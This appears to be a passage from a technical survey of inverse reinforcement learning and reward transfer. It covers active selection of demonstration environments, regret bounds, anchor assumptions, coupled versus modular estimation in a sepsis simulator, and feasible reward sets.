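The general proof tracks the determinant of H_k over the d_U revealed directions. Observing the expert in P multiplies this determinant by at least 1 + g_k(P), so repeated large gains would make it grow very fast. But each demonstration environment adds at most N²/τ to any eigenvalue (if each state-action pair has its own weight), so the logarithm of the determinant grows at most like d_U log k. The gains never rise, because H_k only grows. After k rounds of active choice, every gain is therefore at most of order d_U log(k)/k. Using estimated gains loosens this bound by only a constant factor.

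Multiplying by β_k² gives Theorem 3.6 of the paper. With high probability, the regret in every environment of the set is at most of order

d⋆d_U/(nm),

up to logarithmic factors. The number of environments does not appear. For plain cycling, the same analysis gives d⋆|𝒫|/(nm), where |𝒫| is the number of environments, because a learner that cycles keeps returning to environments that have nothing left to reveal.

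The theorem requires that the initial cycling take up at most half the rounds and that m be at most d⋆N²/τ. Batches larger than that still reduce the noise, but the bound stops improving. The limit on m is generous, since with deterministic dynamics and N = 100 it allows 10,000 demonstrations per round for each revealed direction.

Villin and colleagues also improve on the 2024 treatment of imperfect experts. If the expert's behavior is optimal for some reward very close to the true one, the bound grows only by a constant (about 16, based on the proof) times the expert's own regret. The 2024 error term can be far larger than this regret, even before transfer multiplies it. However, the new result requires the two rewards to be extremely close, within about τ/(N(N + 1)) of each other in the revealed directions.

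### Why the warm-up is so long

The learner may stop cycling only when the least-measured direction has enough curvature. If λ_k is the smallest eigenvalue of H_k over the revealed directions, the condition is

λ_k ≥ 2N²(N + 1)²β_n²/τ²,

again with one weight per state-action pair. It guarantees that the estimate is within τ/(N(N + 1)) of the true weights in every revealed direction, which is close enough for the first step of the regret bound.

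In the paper's experiments, N = 100 and τ = 0.05, so the weights would have to be accurate to about 0.000005. If the dynamics are deterministic and the set reveals 80 directions, the warm-up would take more than a billion demonstrations at 95% confidence, because each demonstration adds at most N²/τ = 200,000 to λ_k. The experiments used 100 demonstrations, so the theorem does not cover any of the experiments.

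Much of this caution comes from the bound on how fast the curvature changes. The bound allows for a trajectory on which every action is as surprising as possible, and always in the same direction, which gives the factor N(N + 1). The condition also requires the same accuracy in every direction, including those that matter little in any environment. The learner cannot check the condition, because λ_k depends on the true weights. In practice, Villin and colleagues use a third of the rounds for cycling.

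### Environments outside the set

A target outside the set may depend on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. Let g_⊥(P) be the largest curvature of f*_P in any such direction, and let B be the known limit on the length of θ^E. Theorem 3.7 bounds the regret in every target P by a sum of two terms, of order

d⋆d_U/(nm) and g_⊥(P)B².

The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second is a bias like the one in the single-expert theorem, and only a different set of environments can reduce it.

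Both terms hide factors that depend on the target. One affects only the first term and is large if the target relies on states that the sources rarely visit. A more serious factor grows exponentially with s, the sine of the largest angle between the directions that the target reveals and those that the set reveals. With the experiments' settings and B = 1, this factor exceeds 10¹⁷⁰ at an angle of only 0.06°.

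This explosion is avoidable. The curvature never exceeds N²/τ, and the unrevealed part of the error has length at most 2B, of which at most a fraction s matters in the target. With perfect data, the regret is therefore at most

2N²B²s²/τ.

This version is not in the paper. At 0.06° it gives 0.4, but at 1° it gives 122, which is more than any policy could lose in those experiments.

### Earlier rules for choosing environments

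In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) introduced the idea of a learner that chooses the dynamics. Their expert is perfectly rational, with no regularizer, and has a state-only reward. If the learner can choose any dynamics, it needs only a logarithmic number of environments to find the reward up to a constant and a positive scale factor. If it must choose from a fixed set of environments, they show that greedily picking the most informative one is close to the best strategy, because each environment adds less information the more the learner has already seen.

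In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the learner add a known reward of its own to each task, which also fixes the scale of the unknown reward. In every state, the expert can stay put or leave for a reference state worth zero, and it stays only if the unknown reward plus the added one is positive. The learner runs a binary search in all the states at once, adjusting the added reward so that each demonstration halves the range of possible values. For rewards between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations are enough to find every state's reward to within 0.001.

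The learner can be this fast only because the expert never makes mistakes and shows what it would do in every state. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the learner cannot choose. The learner proposes a policy, and the human demonstrates a better one only if its loss exceeds ε. Each correction rules out about half of the remaining rewards, and the learner needs at most order d² log(d/ε) corrections for d unknown values. When the human shows single trajectories instead of full policies, the bound grows to order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

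Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over rewards. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected loss under this distribution, and they observe the expert in the environment where this lowest loss is largest. If this loss is zero in every environment, optimizing the average reward under the distribution gives an optimal policy in each one. They do not bound the number of demonstrations, and the number of policies that the learner must compute grows with the square of the number of rounds. The information gain takes less computation because it reuses policies from the reward estimation.

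A version of the rule was tested in simulated control tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert. Compared with picking environments at random, it raised the score in unseen environments from 53 to 71 in a continuous maze and from 53 to 69 for a swimming robot. For two other robots, it scored slightly lower than picking at random (52 against 56, and 35 against 40).

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the setting whose demonstration would, on average, tell the learner most about the reward. Their experiments vary only the starting state. When the beliefs about the reward are roughly Gaussian, this expected information is about

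½ log det(I + H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2)),

which is half of a criterion that Villin and colleagues use in their experiments in place of the largest ratio. Their theorem holds for either choice.

A simpler rule, which starts demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, failed badly in one of the tests by Bajgar and colleagues. The grid contained a "jail", a state the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert picks at random, and the rule therefore started every demonstration there. These demonstrations taught the learner nothing, because the expert would act randomly in jail under any reward.

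### Results in random environments

Villin and colleagues compared these strategies in the same random environments where they tested cloning against IRL (20 states, 5 actions, deterministic transitions). A search program put together sets of ten, aiming for particular principal angles. The average angles that it reached, converted from radians, were:

| Training set | Second angle | Largest angle |
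|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0° | 0° |
| Similar | 0° | 56° |
| Uniformly diverse | 1.7° | 66° |
| Arbitrarily diverse | 33° | 83° |

The search missed some of its targets by a wide margin, such as the second angle of 45° for the uniformly diverse sets.

The following table gives each method's regret, multiplied by 100, in the worst of the 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. The unseen environments had random transitions, unlike the training environments. GAIL and RIME, like cloning, imitate the expert without returning a reward. GAIL trains its policy against a classifier, and RIME fits one policy to experts from several environments.

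| Method | Arbitrarily diverse | Uniformly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| Cycling, then active choice | 13.6 | 2.9 |
| Environment design | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| Cycling only | 19.6 | 3.2 |
| Behavioral cloning, one environment | 20.0 | 15.1 |
| IRL, one environment | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| RIME | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| GAIL, one environment | 96.1 | 26.6 |

These regrets are small. The best method's worst regret is 0.126, while the true rewards are at most about 0.17 per step, or 17 over the whole task.

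Active choice made little difference in the uniformly diverse sets, where it picked the environments about equally often. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, it concentrated on environments that resembled many others and on the one least like the rest. Skipping the warm-up worked best. Cycling for a third of the rounds raised the worst regret within the training set by about 15%, and cycling throughout roughly tripled it.

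The theory does not explain this advantage. The theorem favors active choice over cycling only if the set has more environments than revealed directions, and here there were ten environments and up to 99 directions.

The angles are no better as a guide. The two-expert theorem's angle factor is about 4,400 at 1.7° and 13 at 33°, yet almost every method did much better with the uniformly diverse sets. Pairwise angles are a poor measure of what ten environments reveal together, as the example of the robot with a dock and two rooms showed. Another possible reason is that the search program created diversity partly by sending the agent back to its starting state, which may have given the expert fewer chances to visit other states.

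### Why copying beat a reward from one environment

Behavioral cloning and IRL have similar biases from unrevealed directions, since cloning with perfect data amounts to learning the reward τ log π^E. This bias alone therefore does not explain why cloning did better than IRL when both saw only one environment. The IRL algorithm in these experiments learns a different reward that fits the source equally well. It starts with all weights at zero and never changes them in directions that the environment does not reveal, which amounts to assuming that the true reward has no component in those directions.

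Whether the cloned policy or the learned reward transfers better depends on the true reward. Suppose the expert in the two-state example acts in the environment where state 1 is permanent, and leaves state 0 with probability 0.79. The agent then moves to the environment where actions have no effect, so the best policy is uniform. The cloned policy still picks action 1 in state 0 with probability 0.79, while the policy trained on the learned reward, which has zeros in the unrevealed directions, picks it with probability 0.67. The normalized regrets are 0.127 for cloning and 0.042 for the learned reward.

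By contrast, if all states are equally valuable under the true reward, only the immediate reward of each action matters, so the cloned policy is optimal in every environment, but filling in zeros can distort the reward. Planning may make this error worse, because an agent that optimizes a wrong reward seeks out the states where that reward is too high. No experiment has separated these explanations.

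Kleine Buening and colleagues found a more extreme case with the swimming robot. A policy cloned from the standard environment scored 130 in unseen ones, compared with 44 for a reward learned from the same environment and 69 for one learned with environment design. The same swimming motion evidently worked well across the changes in gravity and body shape, so there was little need to infer a reward.

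### Mazes with no way to the goal

The gains from active choice were clearest in a set of 100 mazes on a 7×7 grid. The expert earns a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells, and the mazes differ only in their walls. With active choice from the start, 20 demonstrations gave the same worst-case regret as 100 from cycling. The learner that began by cycling caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing all the mazes in advance, based on what they would reveal if the reward were zero, did worse than cycling, although the same shortcut had worked fairly well in the random environments.

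About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls separated the start from every goal, and the active learner often picked them. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that such mazes "yield no information at all", and they considered it an advantage that their rule avoids them. The rule avoids them because no policy can do much worse than the best one when no goal can be reached.

An expert in an open maze with unreachable goals wanders at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all the reachable cells. If one of them had a reward, the expert would go there more often. In a solvable maze, the expert tends to walk to a goal and wait, so the learner gets little data about the other cells. Only three of the 245 state-action pairs have a reward, so the learner mostly has to find out where the reward is zero.

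The expert also acts at random in the jail, where the learner gains nothing. In the maze, however, a different reward would have changed the expert's behavior, and the information matrix measures this sensitivity. The model of Kleine Buening and colleagues also makes an indifferent expert choose at random, so an unsolvable maze can be informative under their own assumptions. Their claim that it is uninformative would hold for an expert with no regularizer, because such an expert could act in any way when indifferent.

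## What if the target dynamics must be learned from data?

The bounds so far assume that the agent can find the optimal policy for the learned reward in the target environment, which requires knowing the target's transition law. If we only have logged data from the target, we must estimate this law, and the estimation errors affect both the angle we use to predict transfer and the policy itself.

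### Estimated angles

The error bound that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give for the angle between two experts applies to every principal angle, including θ_max between the source P⁰ and the target P. If we compute the angles from estimates P̂⁰ and P̂, each sine is off by at most

γH_γ √(|S|/|A|) · (‖P⁰ − P̂⁰‖ + ‖P − P̂‖).

To see why, let Π⁰ and Π be the projections onto the two shaping subspaces. The sines are singular values of (I − Π⁰)Π, and changing a matrix shifts each singular value by at most the norm of the change. Replacing either projection with its estimate changes the matrix by at most the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces, and the earlier bound on θ_max limits that sine.

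To be safe, we can add this error to the estimated sine before using the single-expert bound. But keeping the margin small takes a lot of data. In the earlier example with 36 states, the factor multiplying the error in the dynamics is 27, so even if we know the source exactly, guaranteeing the sine to within 0.1 requires ‖P − P̂‖ to be below 0.0037. For a state-action pair with two equally likely next states, that takes about 36,000 observations of that pair alone.

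### The source and target equations

Even with an accurate angle, the agent still needs a policy. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the whole path from logged data to a target policy. The learner has transitions (s, a, s') from both environments, but no rewards. The expert chose the actions in the source log, while any policy could have chosen those in the target log. The environments share a reward but can differ in their dynamics, discount factors (γ₀ in the source, γ in the target) and temperatures (1 in the source, τ in the target).

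One expert identifies the reward only up to shaping, so the learner needs a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. Hao and colleagues use an anchor, which consists of a policy ω (μ in their paper) and a function g of the state. They require

Σₐ ω(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s) in every state s.

The most common anchor fixes the reward of one action, as economists do when they set its payoff to zero in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows how an anchor of this kind determines the expert's value function v. With a₀ as the anchor action, the formula for feasible rewards becomes

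v(s) = g(s) − log π^E(a₀|s) + γ₀ Σ P⁰(s'|s, a₀)v(s').

This is the value equation of an agent that always takes a₀ and receives g(s) − log π^E(a₀|s) at each step, and it has exactly one solution. If the expert rarely takes a₀, the other actions must be much better, so the state has a high value compared with the known payoff of a₀.

Hao and colleagues use an equivalent equation from van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, which also covers anchors that mix several actions. Its unknown is a function q₀ of the state and action:

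q₀ = log π^E − g + γ₀P⁰_ω q₀.

Here P⁰_ω averages q₀ over the next state and over the action that ω would take there. (This version is for a uniform reference policy, up to a constant.) The reward is then

r(s, a) = q₀(s, a) − Σ_b ω(b|s)q₀(s, b) + g(s),

which we can shorten to r = Tq₀ + g. The operator T subtracts the anchor's average in each state.

In the target environment, the optimal action values q satisfy

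q = Tq₀ + g + γP V(q), where V(q)(s) = τ log((1/|A|) Σₐ exp(q(s, a)/τ)).

The agent's policy is the softmax of q/τ. Both transition laws appear only in averages over the next state, so the learner can estimate these averages from the logs.

### Two ways to combine the logs

The obvious method, which Hao and colleagues call modular, solves the source equation first, then treats the resulting reward as correct and solves the target equation. The two steps can use separate software, and whoever estimates the reward needs no target data.

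The coupled method solves for q₀ and q together. It minimizes

(β/2)‖q₀‖² + ½‖q‖² + ⟨ℓ₀, b₀⟩ + ⟨ℓ, b⟩

over q₀ and q while maximizing over ℓ₀ and ℓ. Here b₀ and b are the residuals of the source and target equations, meaning the right-hand side minus the left. The functions ℓ₀ and ℓ weight the residuals of different state-action pairs, and the maximization penalizes any residual that remains. The modular method uses the same kind of objective, but optimizes the source and target parts one after the other.

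With unlimited data and exact optimization, both methods give the same answer. They differ when the learner has not solved the source equation exactly, for example because it stopped early or its function approximator cannot represent the solution.

### Why the source residual cancels

A pair of scalar equations, which is not from the paper, shows the mechanism. Let the source equation be x = 1 + 0.9x, so x = 10, and let the target equation be y = x + 0.9y, so y = 100. Suppose the learner's source estimate is x = 9.5. The source residual is

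b₀ = 1 + 0.9 × 9.5 − 9.5 = 0.05.

A modular learner puts 9.5 into the target equation and gets y = 95. The small residual has become an error of 5 because each equation multiplies errors by 10.

The residual also shows how far off x is. Dividing 0.05 by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5, which is exactly the missing amount. If we add this correction to the target equation, it becomes

y = x + b₀/(1 − 0.9) + 0.9y.

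Since b₀ = 1 − 0.1x, the first two terms sum to x + (10 − x) = 10 for any x. The error in the source estimate therefore cancels, and y = 100.

The coupled objective makes this correction through the weights. When β = 0, the slopes in x and y must be zero at the solution, which requires ℓ = 10y = 1,000 and ℓ₀ = 10ℓ = 10,000. If x falls by 0.5, the target term falls by 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 and the source term rises by 10,000 × 0.05 = 500, so they cancel. In the modular method, the source weight is only 10x = 100 because it depends on the source problem alone, and nothing offsets the change of 500 in the target term.

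The same algebra works with matrices. Hao and colleagues show that the coupled method's target residual is, to first order,

b + T(I − γ₀P⁰_ω)⁻¹b₀.

Because b₀ = log π^E − g − (I − γ₀P⁰_ω)q₀, the inverse turns the last term of b₀ into −q₀. This cancels the Tq₀ in b, so the corrected residual no longer depends on q₀.

The remaining error comes from estimating the two transition laws, and coupling does not reduce it. Suppose the learner uses the source log to estimate 0.89 instead of 0.9 in the source equation. Then x = 1/(1 − 0.89) ≈ 9.09 and y ≈ 90.9, even if the learner solves the estimated equations perfectly.

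### When the modular method does as well or better

If a modular learner solves its estimated source equation exactly, there is no residual to cancel, and the two methods have the same first-order error. With a finite state space, solving the equation exactly can be a routine linear computation if the log contains enough examples of the anchor policy's actions. Coupling is therefore most useful with neural networks or other approximations that leave a residual.

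A residual can even be helpful. Suppose the learner estimates 0.89 but chooses the true value, 10, from only a few candidates for x. The estimated residual is 1 + 8.9 − 10 = −0.1. The modular method leaves x at 10 and gets y = 100, while the correction changes x to 9.09 and y to 90.9. The residual here comes from the error in the estimated dynamics, not from an error in x.

Hao and colleagues caution that coupling is not guaranteed to outperform the modular method in every finite sample. Their asymptotic comparison allows for cases where the source part of the modular method's variance comes from the difference between the transition error and the residual error, which can vary less than the transition error alone.

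Both methods are still affected by errors in the estimate of the expert's policy, π^E. The main analysis treats π^E as known, but in practice the learner estimates it from demonstrations, and small errors in the probabilities of rare actions can cause large errors in log π^E. Hao and colleagues derive a further correction that removes the first-order effect of this error too.

### From value errors to regret

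For finite classes of candidate functions that include the true ones, Hao and colleagues bound the squared error in q, averaged over the target log. With high probability it is at most

M₀/√n₀ + M/√n,

up to logarithmic factors, where n₀ and n are the numbers of source and target transitions. Both methods have this rate, and only the constants differ. The theorem therefore does not prove that coupling is better.

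The constants depend on how well the logs cover the relevant behavior. The target log must cover the state-action pairs that the optimal target policy visits. For the coupled method, the source log must also cover those pairs, because the target equation feeds back into the source estimate. The modular bound instead requires the source log to cover everything in the target log.

Both methods also need the source log to cover the trajectories of the anchor policy. If the anchor is "no treatment", the learner must estimate what happens to patients who are never treated, but the expert's records mostly show treated patients. An anchor closer to the expert's behavior is easier to estimate.

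To convert value error into regret, Hao and colleagues prove that

discounted regret ≤ C_π‖q̂ − q‖, with C_π = H_γ B√(|A|κ/ε_π)/τ.

Here B bounds the size of the action values, κ ≥ 1 measures how well the target log covers the optimal policy, and ε_π is the smallest probability that the optimal policy gives to any action. The bound on regret shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data from both environments.

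The divergence formula for regret gives a faster rate because the KL divergence between two softmax policies is at most quadratic in the difference between their action values. Discounted regret is therefore at most H_γ/(4τ) times the squared error in q, summed over actions and averaged over the states that the learned policy visits. This bound, which is not in the paper, shrinks as n^(−1/2), but it requires the target log to cover the learned policy's states as well as the optimal policy's.

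### The sepsis experiment

Hao and colleagues tested the methods on Oberst and Sontag's 2019 simulator of sepsis treatment. They used a version with 128 patient states and 20 steps. At each step, the agent decides whether to use antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors, which gives eight actions. The discount factor is 0.95 in the source and 0.975 in the target.

The target dynamics differ only slightly from the source's. For a given state and action, an average of 1.5% and at most 2.6% of the probability moves to different next states. Both environments allow the same transitions, so the experiment does not test what happens when the target has outcomes that the source log could never contain.

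The target log has 25,000 episodes. The source log has between 2,500 and 12,500, because expert data are often scarcer than ordinary records. The table below shows averages over 100 runs with the smallest source log. "Coupled from modular" starts from the modular solution and adjusts q₀ and q jointly.

| Measure | Modular | Coupled | Coupled from modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, τ = 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
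| Regret, τ = 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 0.0571 |
| Regret, τ = 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 0.0547 |
| Squared error in action values, τ = 0.05 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Squared error in state values, τ = 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared error in reward, τ = 0.05 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |

The coupled methods predicted patient outcomes much more accurately than the modular method, although the gap narrowed as the source log grew. They barely improved treatment choices, reducing regret by between 1% and 4%. A policy depends only on the differences between the values of actions in the same state, so an error that shifts all those values equally doesn't affect it. The coupled methods also did better on the target measures in a second test with a shift about six times larger.

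The last row of the table shows that a good policy does not imply an accurate reward. With "no treatment" as the anchor, the learner computes each reward by subtracting the estimate for no treatment, so an error in that estimate affects the rewards of all seven other actions. The method that started from the modular solution had large errors in this estimate, and its reward was worse than the modular solution's.

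It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the cancellation. The coupled methods used a penalty of β = 100 on q₀, while the corresponding weight in the modular objective was 1. When Hao and colleagues set β to zero, the errors in q₀ and the reward grew substantially, but the target values and regret remained competitive. This suggests that the accurate source estimates came from the penalty but the target results did not depend on it. None of the three methods solves the source equation by linear algebra, which is feasible with 128 states, so a modular learner that does would be a useful comparison.

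The regret theorem is far too loose to explain these results. At τ = 0.05, the optimal policy gives its most likely action a probability of 0.844 on average, so in some state another action has a probability of at most 0.022. C_π is therefore at least 15,000B. Multiplying it by the coupled method's error of 1.8 gives a bound of at least 27,000 times the largest action value.

### What the anchor assumes

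These regrets, like the regret in the theorem, measure performance under the anchored reward. Demonstrations from one environment cannot show whether that reward is the expert's. Hao and colleagues state explicitly that they study what happens after someone has chosen an anchor, and they do not claim to resolve the ambiguity.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction". This is right for the source environment, where every policy with positive action probabilities can be explained by some reward that satisfies the anchor. Once the dynamics change, the anchor becomes a substantive assumption, as in the econometric models.

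The two-state example is an extreme case. In the source, actions do not affect the next state and the expert chooses uniformly, so the recovered reward is simply g(s) for both actions. The demonstrations add nothing to it. In the target where state 1 is permanent, three choices of g have the following effects at τ = 1:

| g(0), g(1) | Chance of leaving state 0 | True normalized regret |
|---|---|---|
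| 0, 1 (correct) | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| 0, −1 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

All three rewards fit the expert perfectly. If we measured each policy's regret under its own anchored reward, as in the sepsis experiment, it would be zero in every row.

We can work out in general how a wrong anchor affects the target. Let d(s) be the error in g(s), and let w(s) be the discounted total of d that an agent would collect by following the anchor policy in the source, starting in state s. The anchored reward then differs from the true one by the shaping reward (E − γ₀P⁰)w. In the target, we can subtract the harmless reward (E − γP)w, which leaves

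(γP − γ₀P⁰)w.

If e is the largest absolute entry of this difference, then

true regret ≤ regret under the anchored reward + 2e,

in normalized units, by the same argument as for the bound without curvature. More data can reduce only the regret under the anchored reward. The term 2e is a form of the single-source bias, now expressed in terms of the anchor's error.

If g is wrong by the same amount in every state, w is constant and the error is harmless. The anchor only needs to get the differences between states right. If both discount factors were 0.95 and the dynamics changed as in the main sepsis experiment, an anchor error that varied by 0.1 between states could make 2e as large as about 0.1. The measured regret of 0.168 is a discounted total and corresponds to only 0.004 in normalized units. A wrong anchor can also matter when only the discount factor changes.

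Some anchors are easier to defend than others. In a classic model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine. If a new engine costs the same regardless of the old one's mileage, this anchor is correct up to a constant. In a medical model, setting the reward of "no treatment" to zero in every state would be much harder to justify, because going untreated is worse for a very sick patient than for a healthy one.

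In the sepsis experiment, Hao and colleagues avoid this problem by setting g to the simulator's expected reward for no treatment, a number a hospital would not have. The transferred reward also does not exactly reflect patients' outcomes in the target, because the method carries over expected rewards from the source. The simulator gives +1 when a patient is ready for discharge and −1 when at least two vital measurements are abnormal, so a treatment's expected reward depends on the dynamics, which differ slightly in the target.

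An anchor can also come from measurements, such as the historical records of patients under standard care that Hao and colleagues suggest using. If the records include an outcome that measures the immediate reward, its average in each state gives g, and standard care serves as the anchor policy. This replaces a guess with data, provided that the recorded outcome is what the expert was trying to improve. Villin and colleagues need no anchor because they observe the expert under several dynamics, which requires new demonstrations but no assumption about what any action is worth.

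## What can be guaranteed under other assumptions?

The regret bounds so far assume that the expert's mistakes show how much worse some actions are than others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that without a steep regularizer, the lower half of the two-sided bound fails, so a reward that fits the expert perfectly may be far from the true one.

### A courier who never makes mistakes

Suppose a courier at a depot can take a fast road, which earns 1, or a slow road, which earns 0.9. Both lead back to the depot one step later. There is also a repair shop, where every action earns 0 and leads to the depot. Without a regularizer, the courier takes the fast road every time.

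A learner recovers a reward that is correct except that the slow road earns 0. The courier is exactly optimal under both rewards, so the source error is zero. But the rewards are 0.64 apart, even after we ignore the source's shaping rewards, so the lower half of the bound could hold only with σ_R = 0.

In the target environment, the fast road damages the van, so every trip on it is followed by a step in the repair shop. With γ = 0.9 and a start at the depot, always taking the slow road has a normalized value of 0.9, while taking the fast road has a value of 0.53. An agent with the learned reward takes the fast road and loses 0.37. More demonstrations would not help. An entropy-regularized courier with τ = 0.1 would have revealed the mistake quickly, because it would take the fast road 73% of the time under the true reward and 99.995% of the time under the learned one.

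### Assuming that every feasible reward transfers

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied transfer without a regularizer. They start from the set of all rewards that make the expert optimal,

r = (E − γP)V − ζ,

where V is any function of the state, and ζ is zero for actions the expert takes and nonnegative for the others. The first term is the familiar shaping ambiguity. The second is new and says how much the expert would lose by taking each unused action, which the demonstrations do not show. If the expert is deterministic, the set has the full dimension |S||A|, compared with |S| for a steep regularizer.

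One approach to transferring a reward from the feasible set assumes that every reward feasible in the source environment is also feasible in the target. Its authors consider this assumption unavoidable when the learner sees one expert in one environment and has no other information.

The following argument, which is not in their paper, shows that the assumption is very strong. A shaping reward of the source makes every policy optimal there, so both it and its negative are feasible. By assumption, both are then feasible in the target. Reversing the sign of a reward reverses the sign of every advantage, so the target expert can be optimal under both only if all the advantages are zero. The reward is then a shaping reward of the target too. The two shaping subspaces are therefore equal, and all the principal angles are zero. As in the regularized case, an agent could then simply copy the expert.

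In one experiment by Metelli and colleagues, the agent had to cross a 3×3 grid with an obstacle in the middle, which threw it back with probability 0.8 in the source environment and between 0 and 0.8 in the targets. Behavioral cloning, which copies the expert's actions, got worse as the targets grew less similar to the source, while the learned reward still led to an optimal policy. The assumption cannot have held in those targets, so the theory does not explain why the learned reward succeeded. It may have succeeded because they chose the feasible reward with the largest gap between the expert's action and the alternatives.

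Their theorem concerns a different source of error, which is that the learner does not know the source dynamics. It can ask a simulator for a transition from any state-action pair and ask a deterministic expert for an action in any state. It knows the target's dynamics and its discount factor γ'. If the learner samples all pairs equally often, it needs at most about

γ²R²|S||A| / ((1 − γ')²(1 − γ)²ε²)

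samples, up to logarithmic factors, where R bounds the size of the rewards. With high probability, each reward in the true feasible set then has a partner in the estimated set whose optimal action values in the target differ by at most ε, and vice versa. A policy that is optimal for one partner loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ') under the other, as a discounted total.

With 36 states, 4 actions, both discount factors at 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, limiting this loss to 0.1 in normalized units takes about 5 × 10⁸ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This number is large, but it does not grow exponentially with the horizon, because the learner does not infer the size of a reward from the expert's rare mistakes.

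However, the conclusion is weaker, because the theorem guarantees only that the estimated set contains a good match for the true reward r^E, without identifying it. The zero reward is always in the set, and every policy is optimal for it. In another experiment, on 200 random environments, a learner that picked a random reward from the estimated set improved more slowly than learners that used a sensible rule to choose.

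*Reward Compatibility* (2025) makes two further objections to feasible sets. A learner cannot output the whole set, because it is infinite. The framework also treats all rewards outside the set as equally wrong, so a reward under which the expert is very slightly suboptimal counts the same as one under which the expert does as badly as possible. The source error ε̂ does not have the second problem, since it measures how well each reward fits.

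### Coverage of the target's good policies

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) replace the simulator with a fixed set of recorded episodes. Some policy chose the actions in these episodes, and feedback from the expert shows which actions the expert would take. Tasks last N steps, and there is no regularizer.

The learner estimates the formula that generates all the feasible rewards, rather than a single reward. It plugs the estimated dynamics and expert policy into the formula, then subtracts a penalty that is larger for state-action pairs with little data. For given V and ζ, let r be the reward from the exact formula and r̂ the reward from the estimated one. The penalty ensures that, with high probability, r̂ is at most r everywhere.

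This one-sided error makes planning safe. Suppose that π is within ε̄ of optimal for r, that its values under r and r̂ differ by at most ε, and that the agent finds a policy π̂ within ε' of optimal for r̂. Writing V^π(r) for the total reward π collects, we have

V*(r) ≤ V^π(r) + ε̄ ≤ V^π(r̂) + ε + ε̄ ≤ V^π̂(r̂) + ε' + ε + ε̄ ≤ V^π̂(r) + ε' + ε + ε̄.

The last step uses r̂ ≤ r. The published bound has 2ε̄ in place of ε̄. The learner only has to estimate the reward accurately where one good policy goes. Elsewhere r̂ may be much too low, which at worst discourages the agent from going there.

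For transfer, π has to be a good policy in the target, while the data come from the source. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume that at every step, π visits each state-action pair in the target at most C times as often as the recorded policy visits it in the source. The learner then needs on the order of

N⁴|S|²|A|C/ε²

episodes for small ε, up to logarithmic factors, if it wants the guarantee for all V and ζ at once. If the source data reach a junction in one episode out of 1,000 and every good target policy passes through it, C is at least 1,000. States that no good target policy visits don't matter, so this condition asks for much less than the exploration assumption.

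Coverage and principal angles measure different things. Suppose the source data in the two-state example come from an agent that chooses actions uniformly. The best target policy leaves state 0 at once and stays in state 1. If it chooses randomly between the two actions there, C is only 4. Yet the negated reward fits the source expert perfectly, and in the target it makes an unregularized agent stay in state 0 and lose 0.45 per step.

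The theorem still holds here because it compares r̂ with the exact reward for the same V and ζ. If the learner picks the V and ζ of the negated reward, the theorem bounds the loss under the negated reward. It limits the loss caused by errors in estimating the dynamics and the expert's policy, but the learner still has to know which V and ζ belong to the expert.

### Matching where the expert goes

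A learner can also avoid some of the ambiguity by matching the share of time the expert spends in each state instead of imitating the expert's actions. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers this approach for rewards that depend only on the state and an expert who is optimal without a regularizer. The learner receives the expert's shares and finds the highest-entropy policy that produces them under its own dynamics, along with a reward for which that policy is optimal.

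They compare this learner with one whose expert works under the learner's own dynamics. The difference in plain discounted reward is at most

γH_γ²R · max over (s, a) of ‖P(·|s, a) − P⁰(·|s, a)‖₁,

where P⁰ is the source's transition law, P is the target's, and R is the largest absolute reward.

When the reward depends only on the state, two policies with the same state shares have the same score, so the learner gets the score the expert got in the source. A learner without the mismatch would match an optimal expert in the target and get the best possible score there. The gap between the two learners is therefore the difference between the best scores in the two environments, which is at most proportional to the change in the transition probabilities.

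The same argument shows that matching is impossible if the expert's score was higher than any score achievable in the target. The paper gives a rank condition for when a matching policy exists, but the condition does not require probabilities to be nonnegative, so it can hold even when no such policy exists.

A slightly modified example from the paper shows this. An agent chooses once between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability 1 − ε and to a bad state otherwise. The second always leads to the bad state. The agent stays in whichever state it reaches, earning 1 per step in the good state or −1 in the bad one. If the expert has ε = 0 and the learner has ε = 0.05, the linear equations have a solution, but it requires the learner to choose the first action with probability 1/0.95. This is more than 1, so no policy satisfies the equations.

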